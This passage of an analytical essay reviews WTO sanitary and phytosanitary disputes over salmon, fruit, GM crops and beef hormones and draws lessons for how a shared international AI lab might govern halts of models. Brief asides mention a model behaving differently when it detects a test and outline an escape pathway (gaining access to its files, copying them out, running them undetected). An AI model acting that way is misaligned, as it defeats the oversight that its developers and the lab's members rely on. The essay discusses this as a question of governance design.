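Australia's stated level of protection should have helped Canada, since it allowed some risk. The Appellate Body also accepted that feasible alternatives existed. But it could not tell whether any of them would achieve that level, because Australian officials had never properly assessed how effective each option was and the panel had made no usable findings of its own. The Appellate Body therefore left open whether Australia had breached Article 5.6.

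Australia's poor assessment, which lost it the argument under Article 5.1, thus helped it under Article 5.6. A shared AI lab that copied this test unchanged would reward a member for not studying alternatives to a halt. The problem would be worse if that member also controlled the information needed to study those alternatives. A safer rule would require the halting member to assess the obvious alternatives, such as stopping deployment while research continues, and would count failure to do so against it.

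### Innocent inconsistency

Sykes (2017), in *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade*, doubts that comparisons between different industries reveal much about protectionism. He imagines a country that bans a mildly carcinogenic curing agent in beef, much of which it imports, but allows it in pork, all of which it produces itself. There may be a hidden reason for this suspicious-looking difference, for instance that people eat much less pork. It may also make sense to ban one of two equally dangerous additives and keep the other if only the first has a safe substitute.

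Governments are often inconsistent for reasons that have nothing to do with trade. Sykes notes that regulations vary greatly in their cost per life saved, and that some risks attract far more political attention than others. In the hormones ruling, the Appellate Body acknowledged that governments often set levels of protection one at a time, as risks arise, and concluded that Article 5.5 creates no general duty to be consistent. Sykes concludes that comparisons across industries have "proven useless to date in practice", though he sees value in comparing how a government treats imported and domestic products of the same kind.

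The outcomes of the 1998 cases partly support him, because both bans had already failed for lack of a risk assessment. But his objection is weaker when the comparison is as narrow as in the salmon case, which involved the same diseases and the same Australian waters. The comparison was also useful in practice because, as the Appellate Body pointed out, a measure brought into line with Article 5.1 may still breach Article 5.5 or 5.6. Without a ruling on consistency, Australia could have written a better risk assessment and kept treating salmon more harshly than bait.

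Sykes also observes that a regulation may pass only because its costs fall on foreigners who have no political voice, even if nobody intends to protect domestic industry. This point matters more for a shared AI lab, where a member might likewise halt a project over a risk that it would tolerate if it alone bore the losses. The member's fear could be sincere, but its partners would still bear losses from a level of caution that it does not apply to its own work.

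Even a successful complaint about inconsistency may not reopen a market, because a government can comply by tightening the lenient rule. Australia could have satisfied Article 5.5 by restricting bait and ornamental fish while still keeping salmon out. A member of a shared AI lab could similarly respond by halting more projects, which would not help partners who wanted the work to resume. But if it also stopped its own competing programme, it would lose much of the advantage that a pretextual halt could bring.

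## Japan's fruit disputes (1999 and 2003): when a government may act before the evidence is in

When Europe defended its hormone ban, it chose not to rely on Article 5.7, which lets a government act provisionally while the evidence is insufficient. Japan relied on it in two disputes with the United States over fruit, each time as a fallback in case its main defence failed. Japan lost both disputes. The fallback failed in the first because Japan had not looked for the missing evidence, and in the second because enough evidence already existed.

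### A separate test for every variety

To keep out the codling moth, whose larvae bore into fruit, Japan banned apples, cherries, peaches (including nectarines), walnuts, apricots, pears, plums and quince from the United States and other countries. An exporting country could get the ban lifted for a product by proving that a treatment protected Japan as well as the ban did. In practice this meant fumigation with methyl bromide, sometimes combined with cold storage. Under guidelines that Japan's agriculture ministry developed in 1987, the exporting country then had to run further tests for each additional variety, such as another kind of apple.

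The United States challenged only these extra tests. They made sense if varieties differed in ways that changed how well the treatment killed the moth. Dr Ducom, one of the panel's scientific advisers, thought that neither side had shown much. A few experiments had found differences between varieties in the dose that kills half the insects, but many others had not. Whenever a difference appeared, a confirmatory test showed that the treatment still worked. But he thought the United States was being no more scientific when it extrapolated from these results to every available variety, which he compared to intuition. He regretted that there had been no research programme on the question.

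In *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products* (1999), the Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that Japan lacked sufficient scientific evidence for its variety tests on apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts. The tests therefore breached Article 2.2 unless Article 5.7 excused them. The panel did not have enough evidence to rule under Article 2.2 on the other four products, but the Appellate Body found that the tests on those products breached Article 5.1 because Japan's 1996 risk assessment of codling moth did not mention the variety tests.

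### Why Japan failed the conditions of Article 5.7

The first sentence of Article 5.7 lets a government adopt a provisional measure when evidence is insufficient, provided it bases the measure on the pertinent information available. The second sentence requires a government that keeps the measure to seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period.

Japan argued that only the first sentence of Article 5.7 mattered for the exemption from Article 2.2. On that reading, a government could adopt a measure for lack of evidence and then do nothing to obtain any. The Appellate Body rejected this because Article 2.2 refers to the whole of Article 5.7, whose second sentence opens with "in such circumstances". A measure must meet all four conditions to be exempt, so the panel had gone straight to the second sentence and never decided whether the evidence was insufficient.

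Japan said it was gathering information from its experience of successfully importing new varieties. The Appellate Body agreed that Article 5.7 does not require a particular research method or result. But the information must be relevant to the risk assessment the government still has to make. In this case, the information had to help show whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked, and the panel had found that Japan's information did not address this. A record of safe imports could hardly have done so, because the varieties had entered under the disputed rule and could not show what would happen without it.

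A member of a shared AI lab could make the same mistake. If it halted a model because the model seemed to behave differently when it detected a test, general research on AI accidents, however thorough, would not meet the condition. The member would have to investigate whether this model did behave differently when it detected a test, and whether that made it dangerous.

Japan also failed to review its measure in time. It argued that the review period should start in January 1995, when the SPS Agreement took effect, and should be long enough for experience to accumulate. The EC, a third party in the dispute, did not think four years unreasonable. The Appellate Body acknowledged that the duty to review had existed only since 1995, but still found that Japan had taken too long. How long a government may take depends on the characteristics of the measure and the difficulty of the research, and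 the panel had found that Japan could have collected the missing information relatively easily.

The same four years might therefore have been acceptable if the research had been hard. This flexibility suits AI, where some questions take a few weeks of testing and others need methods that nobody has developed, so no single deadline would fit both. But it also gives the halting member a reason to describe the missing evidence so ambitiously that nobody could produce it soon. Its partners would need a way to challenge that description at the start of the halt.

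The panel had gone beyond the parties' arguments on one point. With help from its experts, it identified a milder alternative to the variety tests, which was to measure how much fumigant each variety takes up (its "sorption level"). It presumed that this would meet the three-part test for less restrictive measures set out in the salmon dispute. The Appellate Body reversed the finding because the United States had never argued for this alternative. It later said that panels have considerable power to investigate, but may not use it to rule for a complainant that has not made its own case. This limit is reasonable between governments that can both hire experts. In a shared AI lab, some members may know too little about the system to propose alternatives, so the founders might want independent evaluators to do so.

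### Apples and fire blight

The second dispute, *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* (2003), concerned fire blight, a disease caused by the bacterium *Erwinia amylovora*. According to the Appellate Body, infected fruit exudes a bacterial ooze, which wind, rain, insects or birds carry to open flowers on the same plant or another. The bacteria multiply there and enter the plant. Fire blight attacks apples, pears, quinces, loquats and several garden plants. It was first reported in New York State in 1793 and had reached New Zealand by 1919, Great Britain by 1957 and Egypt by 1964. The United States accepted for the purposes of the dispute that Japan was free of it.

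Japan admitted American apples only under strict conditions. They had to come from designated orchards in Washington or Oregon that were free of fire blight and of other plants that can host it. Each orchard needed a 500-metre buffer zone around it, and one blighted tree in either disqualified the orchard. Officials inspected both at least three times a year (at blossom, when the fruit was small, and at harvest) and again after any strong storm. Growers had to disinfect the apples, harvesting containers and packing facility with chlorine, and keep fruit for Japan separate from the rest. American officials certified the fruit, and Japanese officials checked their work.

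The panel's own report, *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* (2003), explains why Japan wanted all of this. Japan feared that bacteria could survive in or on apples that looked healthy, and that infected fruit could be shipped by mistake. It knew of no inspection or treatment that would reliably deal with bacteria inside an apple, so it combined many safeguards in what it called a "systems approach". The United States replied that it exported only mature apples without symptoms, and that these do not transmit the disease.

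### Following the disease step by step

To judge these claims, the panel divided the route from an American orchard to a Japanese plant into steps and examined the evidence on each. The following table puts the Appellate Body's summary of the findings in order.

| Step | The panel's finding |
|---|---|
| A mature apple without symptoms carries the bacterium | Infection not established; bacteria inside the fruit not generally established; bacteria on the surface very rare |
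| An immature or damaged apple enters a shipment | Mainly through error or illegal action, risks that the experts called "small" or "debatable" |
| Bacteria survive handling, storage and transport | Possible in infected apples, but unlikely on crates |
| Bacteria pass from an imported apple to a plant in Japan | Unlikely, and not established by any experiment |

Apples could cause an outbreak only if every step occurred, from infection of the fruit to spread of the disease to a plant. The apples that the United States normally sold were unlikely to be infected. An infected apple could get past some of the later steps, but it would probably not pass the disease to a plant. The experts had seen no proof that birds carry the disease from fruit to plants, and the short-distance spread by rain or bees that they considered possible involved flowers. The panel concluded that apples posed a negligible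 risk.

The panel then compared this risk with Japan's requirements and found them "clearly disproportionate". It concluded that the measure had no rational or objective relationship to the evidence, so Japan had breached Article 2.2. The Appellate Body upheld the finding. It treated the disproportion as a way to apply the existing rational-relationship test in this case, and added that other methods might suit other disputes.

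The comparison is hard to reconcile with a government's right to accept no risk at all, and with the Appellate Body's statement in the hormones dispute that a risk need not reach any minimum size. If a negligible risk cannot justify strict rules, a risk seems to need a minimum size after all. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the panel had a low estimate of the danger and, in addition, nobody had shown that the last step could happen. The case is therefore weak authority for striking down strict measures against a small risk that somebody has demonstrated. A shared AI lab that wanted a proportionality test would have to distinguish explicitly between demonstrated and undemonstrated risks. It would also have to consider the size of the possible harm, since a small chance of a catastrophe can justify a costly halt.

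The pathway method could be useful for assessing AI halts. A member that feared a model might escape could be asked which steps an escape requires, such as obtaining access to the model's files, copying them out of the lab and running them elsewhere undetected. Evidence on each step would show where the fear was best founded and which safeguard would address it. But a capable AI system, unlike fire blight, might look for another route when one is closed. A finding that one pathway is unlikely would therefore offer less reassurance about AI than about apples, unless the assessors had also searched seriously for others.

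### Who had to prove that safeguards would fail

Japan objected that the panel had trusted its own experts over Japan's judgement. Japan had given weight to the disease's repeated ocean crossings, which nobody could fully explain, and called this approach scientific and prudent. The Appellate Body held that a panel need not give precedence to the importing government's view of the science, because doing so would conflict with its duty to assess the facts objectively.

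Japan also argued that the United States should have disproved the danger from infected apples. The Appellate Body applied the rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. The United States had to make its case about the apples it normally exported, and Japan had to support its claim that controls would fail and that infected fruit would spread the disease. The record contained no evidence that the United States had ever shipped infected apples to Japan. In a shared AI lab, a member claiming that the security measures would fail would likewise need some evidence, such as the results of a test intrusion.

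None of the experts was comfortable with removing every control "in one step", given Japan's island environment and climate. Japan took this as a sign that the risk was real, but the Appellate Body replied that the experts were talking about the consequences of a sudden change in policy. The two experts whom Japan quoted had also said that apples were unlikely to complete the pathway. The experts' advice may still be sensible for AI, where lifting a halt in stages would let a lab check its assumptions while some safeguards remain.

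### What was wrong with the 1999 assessment

Japan's agriculture ministry completed a risk assessment in August 1999, but the panel found that it did not meet the SPS Agreement's definition of one. The Appellate Body agreed, for reasons that would apply to many safety reports.

Japan's officials had assessed all the plants that can carry fire blight together, although the danger varies greatly between them. Nursery stock and budding material are known sources of the disease in some cases, and grouping them with apples made it impossible to tell how much of the risk came from apples. Japan defended this as a choice of method. The Appellate Body answered that governments may organise an assessment around a disease or a product, as long as they give a separate likelihood for each route. It explained that "risk" must connect a harm with a cause, as in the risk of cancer from smoking rather than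 just the risk of cancer.

Where the officials did discuss apples, they noted that the disease could enter but did not properly evaluate how likely this was. The salmon ruling had already rejected Australia's evaluation for the same mistake, and the panel considered Japan's "considerably less substantial".

The officials also considered only the measures Japan already had. They assumed all the requirements would apply together, without asking how much each contributed or whether a few would be enough. Two of the panel's experts, Dr Hale and Dr Smith, thought the officials appeared to have prejudged the result. The Appellate Body held that preconceived views about the measure should not distort an assessment, and that officials should not conduct one to justify a decision they have already made.

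This limits governments' freedom under the hormones ruling to justify a measure with later evidence. A member of a shared AI lab could still commission a favourable report after a pretextual halt, but the report would have to compare the halt with other options, and an honest comparison might show that a narrower restriction would be enough.

Japan raised the question of whether adjudicators should judge an assessment only by the evidence available when officials wrote it. The Appellate Body did not have to answer, because Japan could not identify any later evidence on which the panel had relied. The question would matter more in AI, where a sound assessment could be out of date within months. Judging it by later evidence would be unfair to the member that wrote it, but ignoring that evidence could prolong a halt that no longer had a basis.

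### Why uncertainty is not enough

Because Japan had lost under Article 2.2, the panel turned to Japan's fallback argument under Article 5.7. It placed the burden on Japan to prove that it met the article's conditions, and Japan did not appeal this point. Japan failed the first condition. The panel pointed to 200 years of studies and practical experience with fire blight, and said Article 5.7 was meant for situations with little or no reliable evidence.

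Japan thought this too narrow. It distinguished "new uncertainty", where a newly identified risk has little reliable evidence, from "unresolved uncertainty", where scientists have studied a problem for a long time and still cannot settle it. Japan argued that Article 5.7 covers both, and that the panel had in effect limited it to new uncertainty. It said fire blight mainly involved unresolved uncertainty, because parts of the disease's transmission were still unexplained. Japan also claimed new uncertainty, because having to relax its controls would create a situation on which no evidence yet existed.

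The Appellate Body based its answer on the wording of Article 5.7, which refers to insufficient evidence, not scientific uncertainty, and said the two concepts are "not interchangeable". Because Article 5 as a whole is about risk assessment, the Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, whether in numbers or in words. For fire blight, the test was whether the evidence was enough to evaluate how likely the disease was to enter Japan through American apples, become established and spread. There was plenty of good evidence on this, including on the specific questions Japan had raised, so Japan could not use Article 5.7.

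The United States had argued for a similar reading in the 1999 dispute. Japan objected that this reading would give "sufficient" one meaning in Article 2.2 and another in Article 5.7. The objection has some merit, because evidence can be good enough for an assessment and still fail to support the measure, as happened to Japan in 2003. But that result is logical, since an assessment may well show that a strict measure is unnecessary. If that outcome counted as insufficient evidence, any government whose assessment failed to support its ban could call the ban provisional.

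Japan's argument about new uncertainty fails for a similar reason. Removing any long-standing measure creates conditions that nobody has observed, so the argument would protect almost every measure from review. The United States warned that the exception would then "swallow the whole of the SPS Agreement". An AI halt creates the same problem, because nobody can observe how a model behaves in wide use while the halt prevents that use. This gap in evidence cannot by itself justify continuing the halt, or no halt would ever have to end. Limited trials or evidence from similar systems may fill it.

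Japan's position on unresolved uncertainty was stronger, and the Appellate Body accepted part of it. Article 5.7 can apply where scientists have done much research without reaching reliable or conclusive results, so neither the age of a problem nor the number of studies determines whether it applies. Japan lost because the research on apples had produced results in which the experts had "strong and increasing confidence", even if no one had explained how the disease had crossed oceans. The United States argued persuasively that this gap mattered little when direct evidence showed that mature apples do not spread the disease.

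This may be the most important part of the ruling for AI. A lab might run thousands of tests and still be unable to say how likely the model is to evade control, because nobody knows how well the tests predict its behaviour outside them. A member that halted work for that reason could claim insufficient evidence despite the number of tests. It could not make that claim merely because researchers disagreed about AI in general, if reliable tests had answered the question about this model.

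### Japan's new studies

Japan changed its measure on 30 June 2004, the deadline for complying with the ruling. It reduced the buffer zone from 500 metres to about ten metres and the inspections from three a year to one. It kept the rule that apples must come from designated orchards free of fire blight, along with most of the disinfection and certification requirements. The United States objected again, and the case returned to the original panel, which ruled in *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* (2005).

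This time Japan relied on four new studies and a revised risk analysis. The first tracked bacteria genetically modified to glow, to see whether they could invade mature apples. The second examined how often apples became infected through the stalk and whether the bacteria survived cold storage. The third tested whether flies could carry the disease from blighted mature apples to host plants, and the fourth estimated the probability of long-distance spread through fruit. The first three addressed the steps where Japan's earlier case had been weakest.

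The experts were not convinced. Dr Hayward thought Japan's comparison of options was reasonable and logical, but rejected its conclusions because they depended on assumptions drawn from the new studies. Dr Smith noted that the existence of mature apples with internal infection was still in dispute. He also found it inconsistent that Japan's revised analysis treated bacteria on the surface of the fruit as unimportant when Japan still required growers to disinfect that surface.

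The panel found that most elements of the revised measure still lacked sufficient scientific evidence. It concluded that the evidence did not show that mature apples without symptoms would carry bacteria capable of spreading the disease, even if they came from severely blighted orchards. Japan cited a remark by Dr Smith to support using only blight-free orchards, but the panel gave it little weight because Dr Smith did not know whether his argument was scientific or merely technical.

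Japan had now researched the right questions, which it had failed to do in the codling moth dispute. That did not entitle it to keep most of its controls, because the results also had to support them. The same rule in a shared AI lab would stop a member from prolonging a halt by producing one weak study after another. But judges would have to be able to recognise a weak study, and in a young field experts may not agree on which studies are weak.

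### Is the trigger too narrow?

The line between insufficient evidence and uncertainty is harder to apply than it appears in the apples dispute. A lack of "reliable or conclusive results" from research can justify a provisional measure, but uncertainty that remains after a good assessment cannot. Yet scientists often describe inconclusive research as uncertain. In the 1999 dispute, the EC had proposed a wider reading that would also treat evidence as insufficient if an assessment showed it to be conflicting, inconclusive or uncertain. That reading would have protected a government that carried out an assessment in good faith and found no clear answer.

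Prévost's doubts about the neutrality of science point to another difficulty, because assessors can produce some kind of assessment from very little evidence by filling the gaps with assumptions. Much then depends on what an adjudicator counts as an "adequate" assessment. An adjudicator who accepts rough estimates will seldom find the evidence insufficient, so a government may lose its right to act provisionally because somebody has put a doubtful number on the risk. A more demanding adjudicator will leave governments freer to act, including those using safety as a pretext.

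The narrow trigger also means that, to be safe, a government has to argue that the evidence is sufficient to support its measure and, in case it loses, that the evidence is insufficient for an assessment. Japan did this in both disputes. Each argument may weaken the other, so a government that admits it does not know may harm its main defence.

Under the wider reading, a government could keep a provisional measure for as long as any conflict or doubt remained, and almost every field has some. The duties to investigate and to review would limit this, but only if adjudicators enforced them strictly, as they did in the codling moth dispute. The founders of a shared AI lab may do better to be strict about these duties, making a provisional halt fairly easy to begin but hard to continue without relevant research. This would protect a worried member in the first weeks and later reveal whether it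 was doing the research. The Appellate Body moved some way in this direction in 2008, when it loosened the conditions for adopting a provisional measure.

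## GM crops and hormones again (2006 and 2008): when a settled assessment can be reopened

Japan could not defend its apple rules as provisional, because scientists already knew enough about fire blight to assess the risk. Europe tried the same defence in two later disputes, over genetically modified (GM) crops and again over hormones in beef. In both cases, official experts had already assessed the products, but Europe argued that the evidence was still insufficient. A WTO panel rejected this argument in the GM dispute in 2006. In the hormones dispute in 2008, the Appellate Body held that a country can make this argument if new evidence casts enough doubt on the old assessment.

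### A moratorium that nobody had declared

Companies needed official approval to sell a GM crop in Europe. In June 1999 several member states announced that they would block new approvals until Europe had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Applications stopped reaching a final decision, although no law or published decision suspended the procedure. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2009), describe the moratorium as a political decision to approve nothing until a more rigorous system was in place.

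The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium, the delays to individual applications and a group of national bans. The EC denied that any moratorium existed. The panel found in its 2006 report, *EC–Biotech*, that one had existed from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel.

The complainants also argued that the moratorium had no risk assessment behind it. The panel rejected this claim because it distinguished a rule about products from the way officials run a procedure. The moratorium affected companies waiting to sell seed much as a ban would have, but it did not prohibit any crop or set conditions for selling one. It only postponed the decisions that would have done so. The panel therefore held that the moratorium was not an SPS measure, so the duties to have a risk assessment and sufficient scientific evidence did not apply.

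The rule that did apply, in Article 8 of the SPS Agreement and paragraph 1(a) of its Annex C, requires governments to begin and complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel read this as prohibiting unjustified loss of time, so the reason for a delay matters more than its length.

The EC blamed the delays on requests for more information and on new scientific findings that regulators had to consider. According to Howse and Horn, it cited the Cartagena Biosafety Protocol, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms, which generally gives regulators 270 days to decide but lets them take longer to obtain more information. The panel refused to take the protocol into account because it did not bind every WTO member. The founders of a shared AI lab could avoid this problem by stating in their treaty which outside safety standards its judges should consider.

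The panel accepted that regulators may take the time they reasonably need to check an application, but not that they may wait for better legislation or for scientific uncertainty to be resolved. If caution alone could justify waiting, a government could postpone its decisions indefinitely, and the duty to finish its checks would have no effect. A regulator that lacks evidence can still refuse an application, approve it with conditions or adopt a provisional measure under Article 5.7. The panel found undue delay in the moratorium and in 24 of the 27 applications it examined.

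A member of a shared AI lab could stop work in the same way without ordering a halt. If every large training run needed the approval of all members, one of them could keep asking for another evaluation. If the treaty required a scientific basis only for halts, that member would not have to justify the delay. A duty to decide without undue delay would force it to approve or refuse the run. It could still refuse, but it would have to give reasons that its partners could test.

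Judges can also apply this test without knowing whether a GM crop or an AI model is safe, since they only need to see whether a file has lain untouched for a year. Cho (2009), in *United States—Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC-Hormones Dispute*, refers to his earlier argument that WTO judges should stay out of the science of risk and concentrate on governments' procedural duties. But a member can avoid a finding of delay by requesting evaluations that it does not need, so somebody would have to judge whether each new request could affect the decision.

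### Why the national bans failed

European law also had a safeguard clause that let a member state restrict a GM product the EC had approved. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had used it to adopt nine measures against types of maize and oilseed rape. Unlike the moratorium, these measures restricted particular products, so they had to either rest on a risk assessment or qualify under Article 5.7.

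Mercurio and Shao (2010), in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making*, explain why neither Article 5.7 nor Article 5.1 supported the bans. In each case, one of the EC's own scientific committees had assessed the product and found no risk to human health or the environment. Applying the test from the dispute over Japanese apples, the panel concluded that the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment, because the EC had already assessed each product, so Article 5.7 was not available. The same assessments could not justify the bans under Article 5.1, because they had found the products safe.

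The EC argued that other scientists had raised legitimate questions about the methods and completeness of these assessments. As Howse and Horn observe, its trade lawyers therefore had to persuade the panel that colleagues elsewhere in the Commission had judged the science badly. Howse and Horn believe that public distrust helped to motivate the bans, but that some of the bans also reflected a serious re-examination of the evidence. They think the panel could have been more sensitive to the first assessments' apparent shortcomings, though they concede that deferring to the national governments would have been hard in this case.

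This is the SPS case that most resembles a shared AI lab's situation, because a common body had cleared a product and individual members used a treaty right to stop it anyway. The resemblance is imperfect, since outside countries brought the complaint, not other member states. If the lab followed the panel's reasoning, members would lose their right to a provisional halt as soon as the joint evaluators had assessed a model. That would prevent many pretextual halts, but it would also tie members to the first evaluation even if a better testing method later revealed abilities the evaluators had missed.

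Mercurio and Shao object to the ruling for a similar reason. A country might want more protection than the EC as a whole, and evidence that was good enough for the common assessment might not be enough to answer that country's additional questions. The panel's reasoning seemed to leave such a country no way to act provisionally.

Howse and Horn note that opposition to GM food mixes fears about health with ethical and spiritual objections, which science cannot settle. The panel also held that a measure with both a health purpose and another purpose might fail under the SPS Agreement and still be lawful as far as it served the other purpose, if it complied with the remaining WTO agreements, which do not require a scientific basis. People have moral objections to AI as well, so the founders of a lab would have to decide whether such objections can justify a halt. If they can, a member with a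 weak safety case may present its halt as an ethical one.

### Europe's second hormone ban

After the 1998 ruling against its hormone ban, the EC commissioned 17 studies. Its scientific committee on veterinary measures and public health drew on them in a 1999 opinion, which it reviewed in 2000 and 2002. A 2003 directive banned oestradiol-17β permanently, and the EC said it now had the required risk assessment. The directive banned the other five hormones (testosterone, progesterone, trenbolone acetate, zeranol and MGA) provisionally under Article 5.7, which the EC had declined to use in the first dispute.

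The United States and Canada did not think this was enough. They kept charging the higher duties on European goods that the WTO had permitted, and neither asked a panel to review the new directive. Europe filed its own complaint, which Cho dates to 10 November 2004, arguing that it had complied and that the duties had to end. The judges therefore had to consider whether the new bans were lawful. The case led to the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute* (2008) and a parallel report on Canada.

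The European committee defended the provisional ban by arguing that research had exposed gaps in what was known. According to the WTO Appellate Body, the committee had identified a risk from all six hormones in 1999, with "different levels of conclusive evidence". For the five under the provisional ban, it considered the information inadequate to complete an assessment. By 2002 it had experiments suggesting that the body breaks down zeranol and trenbolone in more complex ways than scientists had assumed. In rabbits, the three synthetic hormones crossed the placenta and affected the foetus to varying degrees at the doses used. But the committee had no new data on testosterone or progesterone that were relevant to beef.

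But the UN agencies' joint committee on food additives had assessed all five hormones, and the Codex commission had adopted standards for four and was working on one for the fifth, MGA. The United States pointed out that scientists had studied the hormones intensively for decades, and that Europe itself had claimed in the first dispute to have enough evidence for a risk assessment.

### How much new evidence is enough

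The panel agreed with all the parties that evidence can be sufficient at one time and insufficient later. But because international standards existed, it required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question the "fundamental precepts of previous knowledge". It took its definition of "critical mass" from a dictionary entry on nuclear physics, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. The panel found that Europe's evidence did not meet this requirement on any point.

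The Appellate Body reversed this part of the ruling because the panel had in effect demanded a scientific revolution. It described scientific change as a spectrum from small advances to rare shifts in the basic understanding of a subject. Small advances do not make old evidence insufficient, but a government need not wait for a revolution. It may act provisionally when new evidence from a qualified and respected source calls into question the relationship between the existing evidence and the conclusions about risk. The new evidence must cast doubt on whether the old evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment.

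The following table applies this test to different kinds of scientific development.

| What has changed | Can the government now act provisionally? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but more research is possible | No, because more research is always possible |
| Science has advanced at the margins | No |
| Respected new evidence casts doubt on whether the old evidence still allows an objective assessment | Yes |
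| New evidence has overturned the basic understanding of the subject, and nobody can yet assess the risk | Yes, but the test does not require this much |
| New evidence allows a proper new assessment | No, the government must carry out that assessment and rely on it |

The parties had suggested examples of such evidence. The United States mentioned a new pathway by which a danger could arise, and Canada mentioned previously unnoticed harm, harm at lower doses than expected and new sources of exposure.

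Europe's best example concerned children. A 1994 study by Klein and colleagues measured oestradiol with a method about 100 times more sensitive than the usual one. Dr Sippell, one of the panel's scientific advisers, called methods of this kind a "quantum leap". The study found much lower natural levels in children before puberty than earlier tests had shown. If children produce less of a hormone than scientists believed, the same residue in a hamburger adds proportionally more to their natural level.

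The panel was not convinced, because nobody had yet validated the method and the study covered only oestradiol, which was not among the five hormones under the provisional ban. The Appellate Body thought the panel had dismissed the study too quickly. Another adviser, Dr De Brabander, had said of the older data, "I just say you don't know that they are good", and even Dr Boobis, who doubted the new method, accepted that the levels in boys were probably lower than scientists had thought. The European committee had relied on the uncertainty about children's hormone levels when it concluded that it could set no safe threshold for any of the six hormones, so the panel should have looked further into what the study meant for the other five.

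This criticism is fair, but it does not show that Europe was right. Europe needed separate evidence to extend its conclusions about oestradiol to synthetic hormones such as trenbolone, much as it had needed separate evidence to go from progesterone to MGA in the first dispute. The Appellate Body said only that the panel had demanded too much evidence and had not investigated enough.

The same test would suit a shared AI lab better than either alternative. Suppose the lab's evaluators have cleared a model because it failed every test of its ability to break into computer networks. An outside team then shows that prompting it differently produces working attacks. The old results may be accurate, but they no longer support the conclusion that the model is safe. A member could halt the model provisionally even if nobody yet knew how dangerous it was.

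The Appellate Body also said that, in return, a government should be able to identify the gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them, and must make its best efforts to do so. In an emergency, judges should take the circumstances into account when they assess these efforts. Europe had to explain which gaps prevented a proper assessment, and the panel was entitled to limit its review to the gaps Europe had named. If a member listed such gaps when a halt began, it would find it harder to give a new reason each time its trading partners answered the last one.

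The Appellate Body still treated the UN committee's assessments as evidence that an assessment was possible. Europe could rebut that evidence, but did not have to overcome the assessments as a legal benchmark, because an international body may have worked with data that are now out of date. Mercurio and Shao welcome this approach as a "tremendous step forward", because it would free a cautious EC member state from an existing European assessment. However, the Appellate Body did not formally overrule *EC–Biotech*, and the nine national bans might have failed the new test too if the later studies did not undermine the earlier conclusions.

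### Does a cautious government need more evidence?

Europe argued that its high level of protection affected whether the evidence was sufficient. The panel disagreed, reasoning that the size of a risk does not depend on how much risk a government will accept, so whether the evidence allows an assessment must be "disconnected" from the level of protection.

This reasoning overlooks how assessors choose what to study. The Appellate Body held that a government seeking more protection than an international standard provides may need to do different research from the research behind that standard. For instance, a government that tolerates no added risk may need to know how tiny doses affect the most sensitive children, while a body that accepts a small risk can study only the average consumer. At the hearing, even the United States and Canada conceded that the chosen level of protection could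 help shape the scope and methods of an assessment.

A government could choose a level of protection so high that no evidence would ever be enough. The Appellate Body tried to prevent this by adding that the chosen level does not decide the outcome in advance, and that judging whether the evidence is sufficient must remain a "rigorous and objective process". But it did not explain how to tell a legitimate additional question from one that is impossible to answer.

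That omission would matter a great deal for AI, because a member that accepted at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe could say, probably correctly, that no existing test can measure risks so small. It could then halt almost any frontier model for as long as it liked. One solution would be to have members declare their tolerance before a dispute arises and apply it to their national AI programmes as well.

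### Respectable science instead of correct science

Europe did claim to have a risk assessment for its permanent ban on oestradiol. The panel consulted six scientists individually. When they disagreed, it sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the opinion it found most specific and best supported. It concluded that the evidence did not support the ban.

The Appellate Body held that this was the wrong job. The government assesses the risk, and the panel only reviews the assessment. It must not decide whether the assessment is correct, but whether it has the support of "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". A panel should proceed in this order:

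- identify the scientific basis of the measure, which may be a minority view;
- check that it comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate science in its field;
- check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence supports the particular conclusions;
- decide whether the results sufficiently warrant the measure.

The panel's scientific advisers may help with each step, but the panel should not ask them whether they would have done the assessment the same way or reached the same result.

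One dispute was over whether the hormone oestradiol damages DNA. If it does, there may be no safe dose, and Europe's refusal to set one would make sense. The panel asked its advisers whether scientists generally accepted this view. The WTO Appellate Body said the panel should instead have started with the studies Europe cited and asked whether they were respectable. One adviser, Dr Cogliano, had said that Europe assumed there was no safe threshold, while the United States and Canada assumed there was one above the levels found in meat. He thought the evidence had demonstrated neither. A panel that chose between these assumptions would therefore be making a policy choice.

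Experts on AI risk often disagree in this way. Two evaluators may agree on every test result and still differ on whether a model that behaves well under observation will behave well elsewhere. Under the 2008 standard, a judge would not have to decide which evaluator is right, and a member imposing a halt could rely on the more worried one if their methods and reasoning were sound.

The standard also gives a dishonest member more leeway, because the member needs only one respectable expert who is worried. But the Appellate Body kept the 1998 requirement to evaluate the specific risk, and the last two steps test the government's own reasoning, so citing an expert's opinion is not enough to pass them.

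Judges must be just as careful in choosing their advisers. Two of the panel's advisers, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had taken part in the UN committee's evaluations of the hormones. Europe's assessment had explicitly challenged those evaluations, so the two scientists were in effect reviewing criticism of their own work. The Appellate Body found that their appointment had compromised the panel's independence and violated Europe's right to a fair process. In AI, many people who understand a frontier model best have helped build or test it. A shared lab would need to let them give evidence but not advise the judges, and it might have to pay outside experts to keep up with its work.

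### Why nobody learned whether the ban was lawful

The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against both parts of the ban, but did not declare either part lawful. It hears appeals on law and cannot investigate the facts afresh. It can complete a panel's analysis only if the panel has made enough factual findings or the parties agree on the facts. Here the Appellate Body found numerous flaws in the panel's work and considered the facts "highly contested". It also had no power to send the case back to the panel.

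The 1998 ruling therefore remained in force, and Europe had not shown that the United States and Canada had to drop their duties. The Appellate Body recommended that the parties start new proceedings without delay to determine whether Europe had complied. According to Cho, the United States submitted a paper on 12 November 2008 about its concerns with the new ruling, two days before WTO members adopted it. Ten years after the first ruling, Europe's hormone ban and the duties imposed in response to the ban were still in place.

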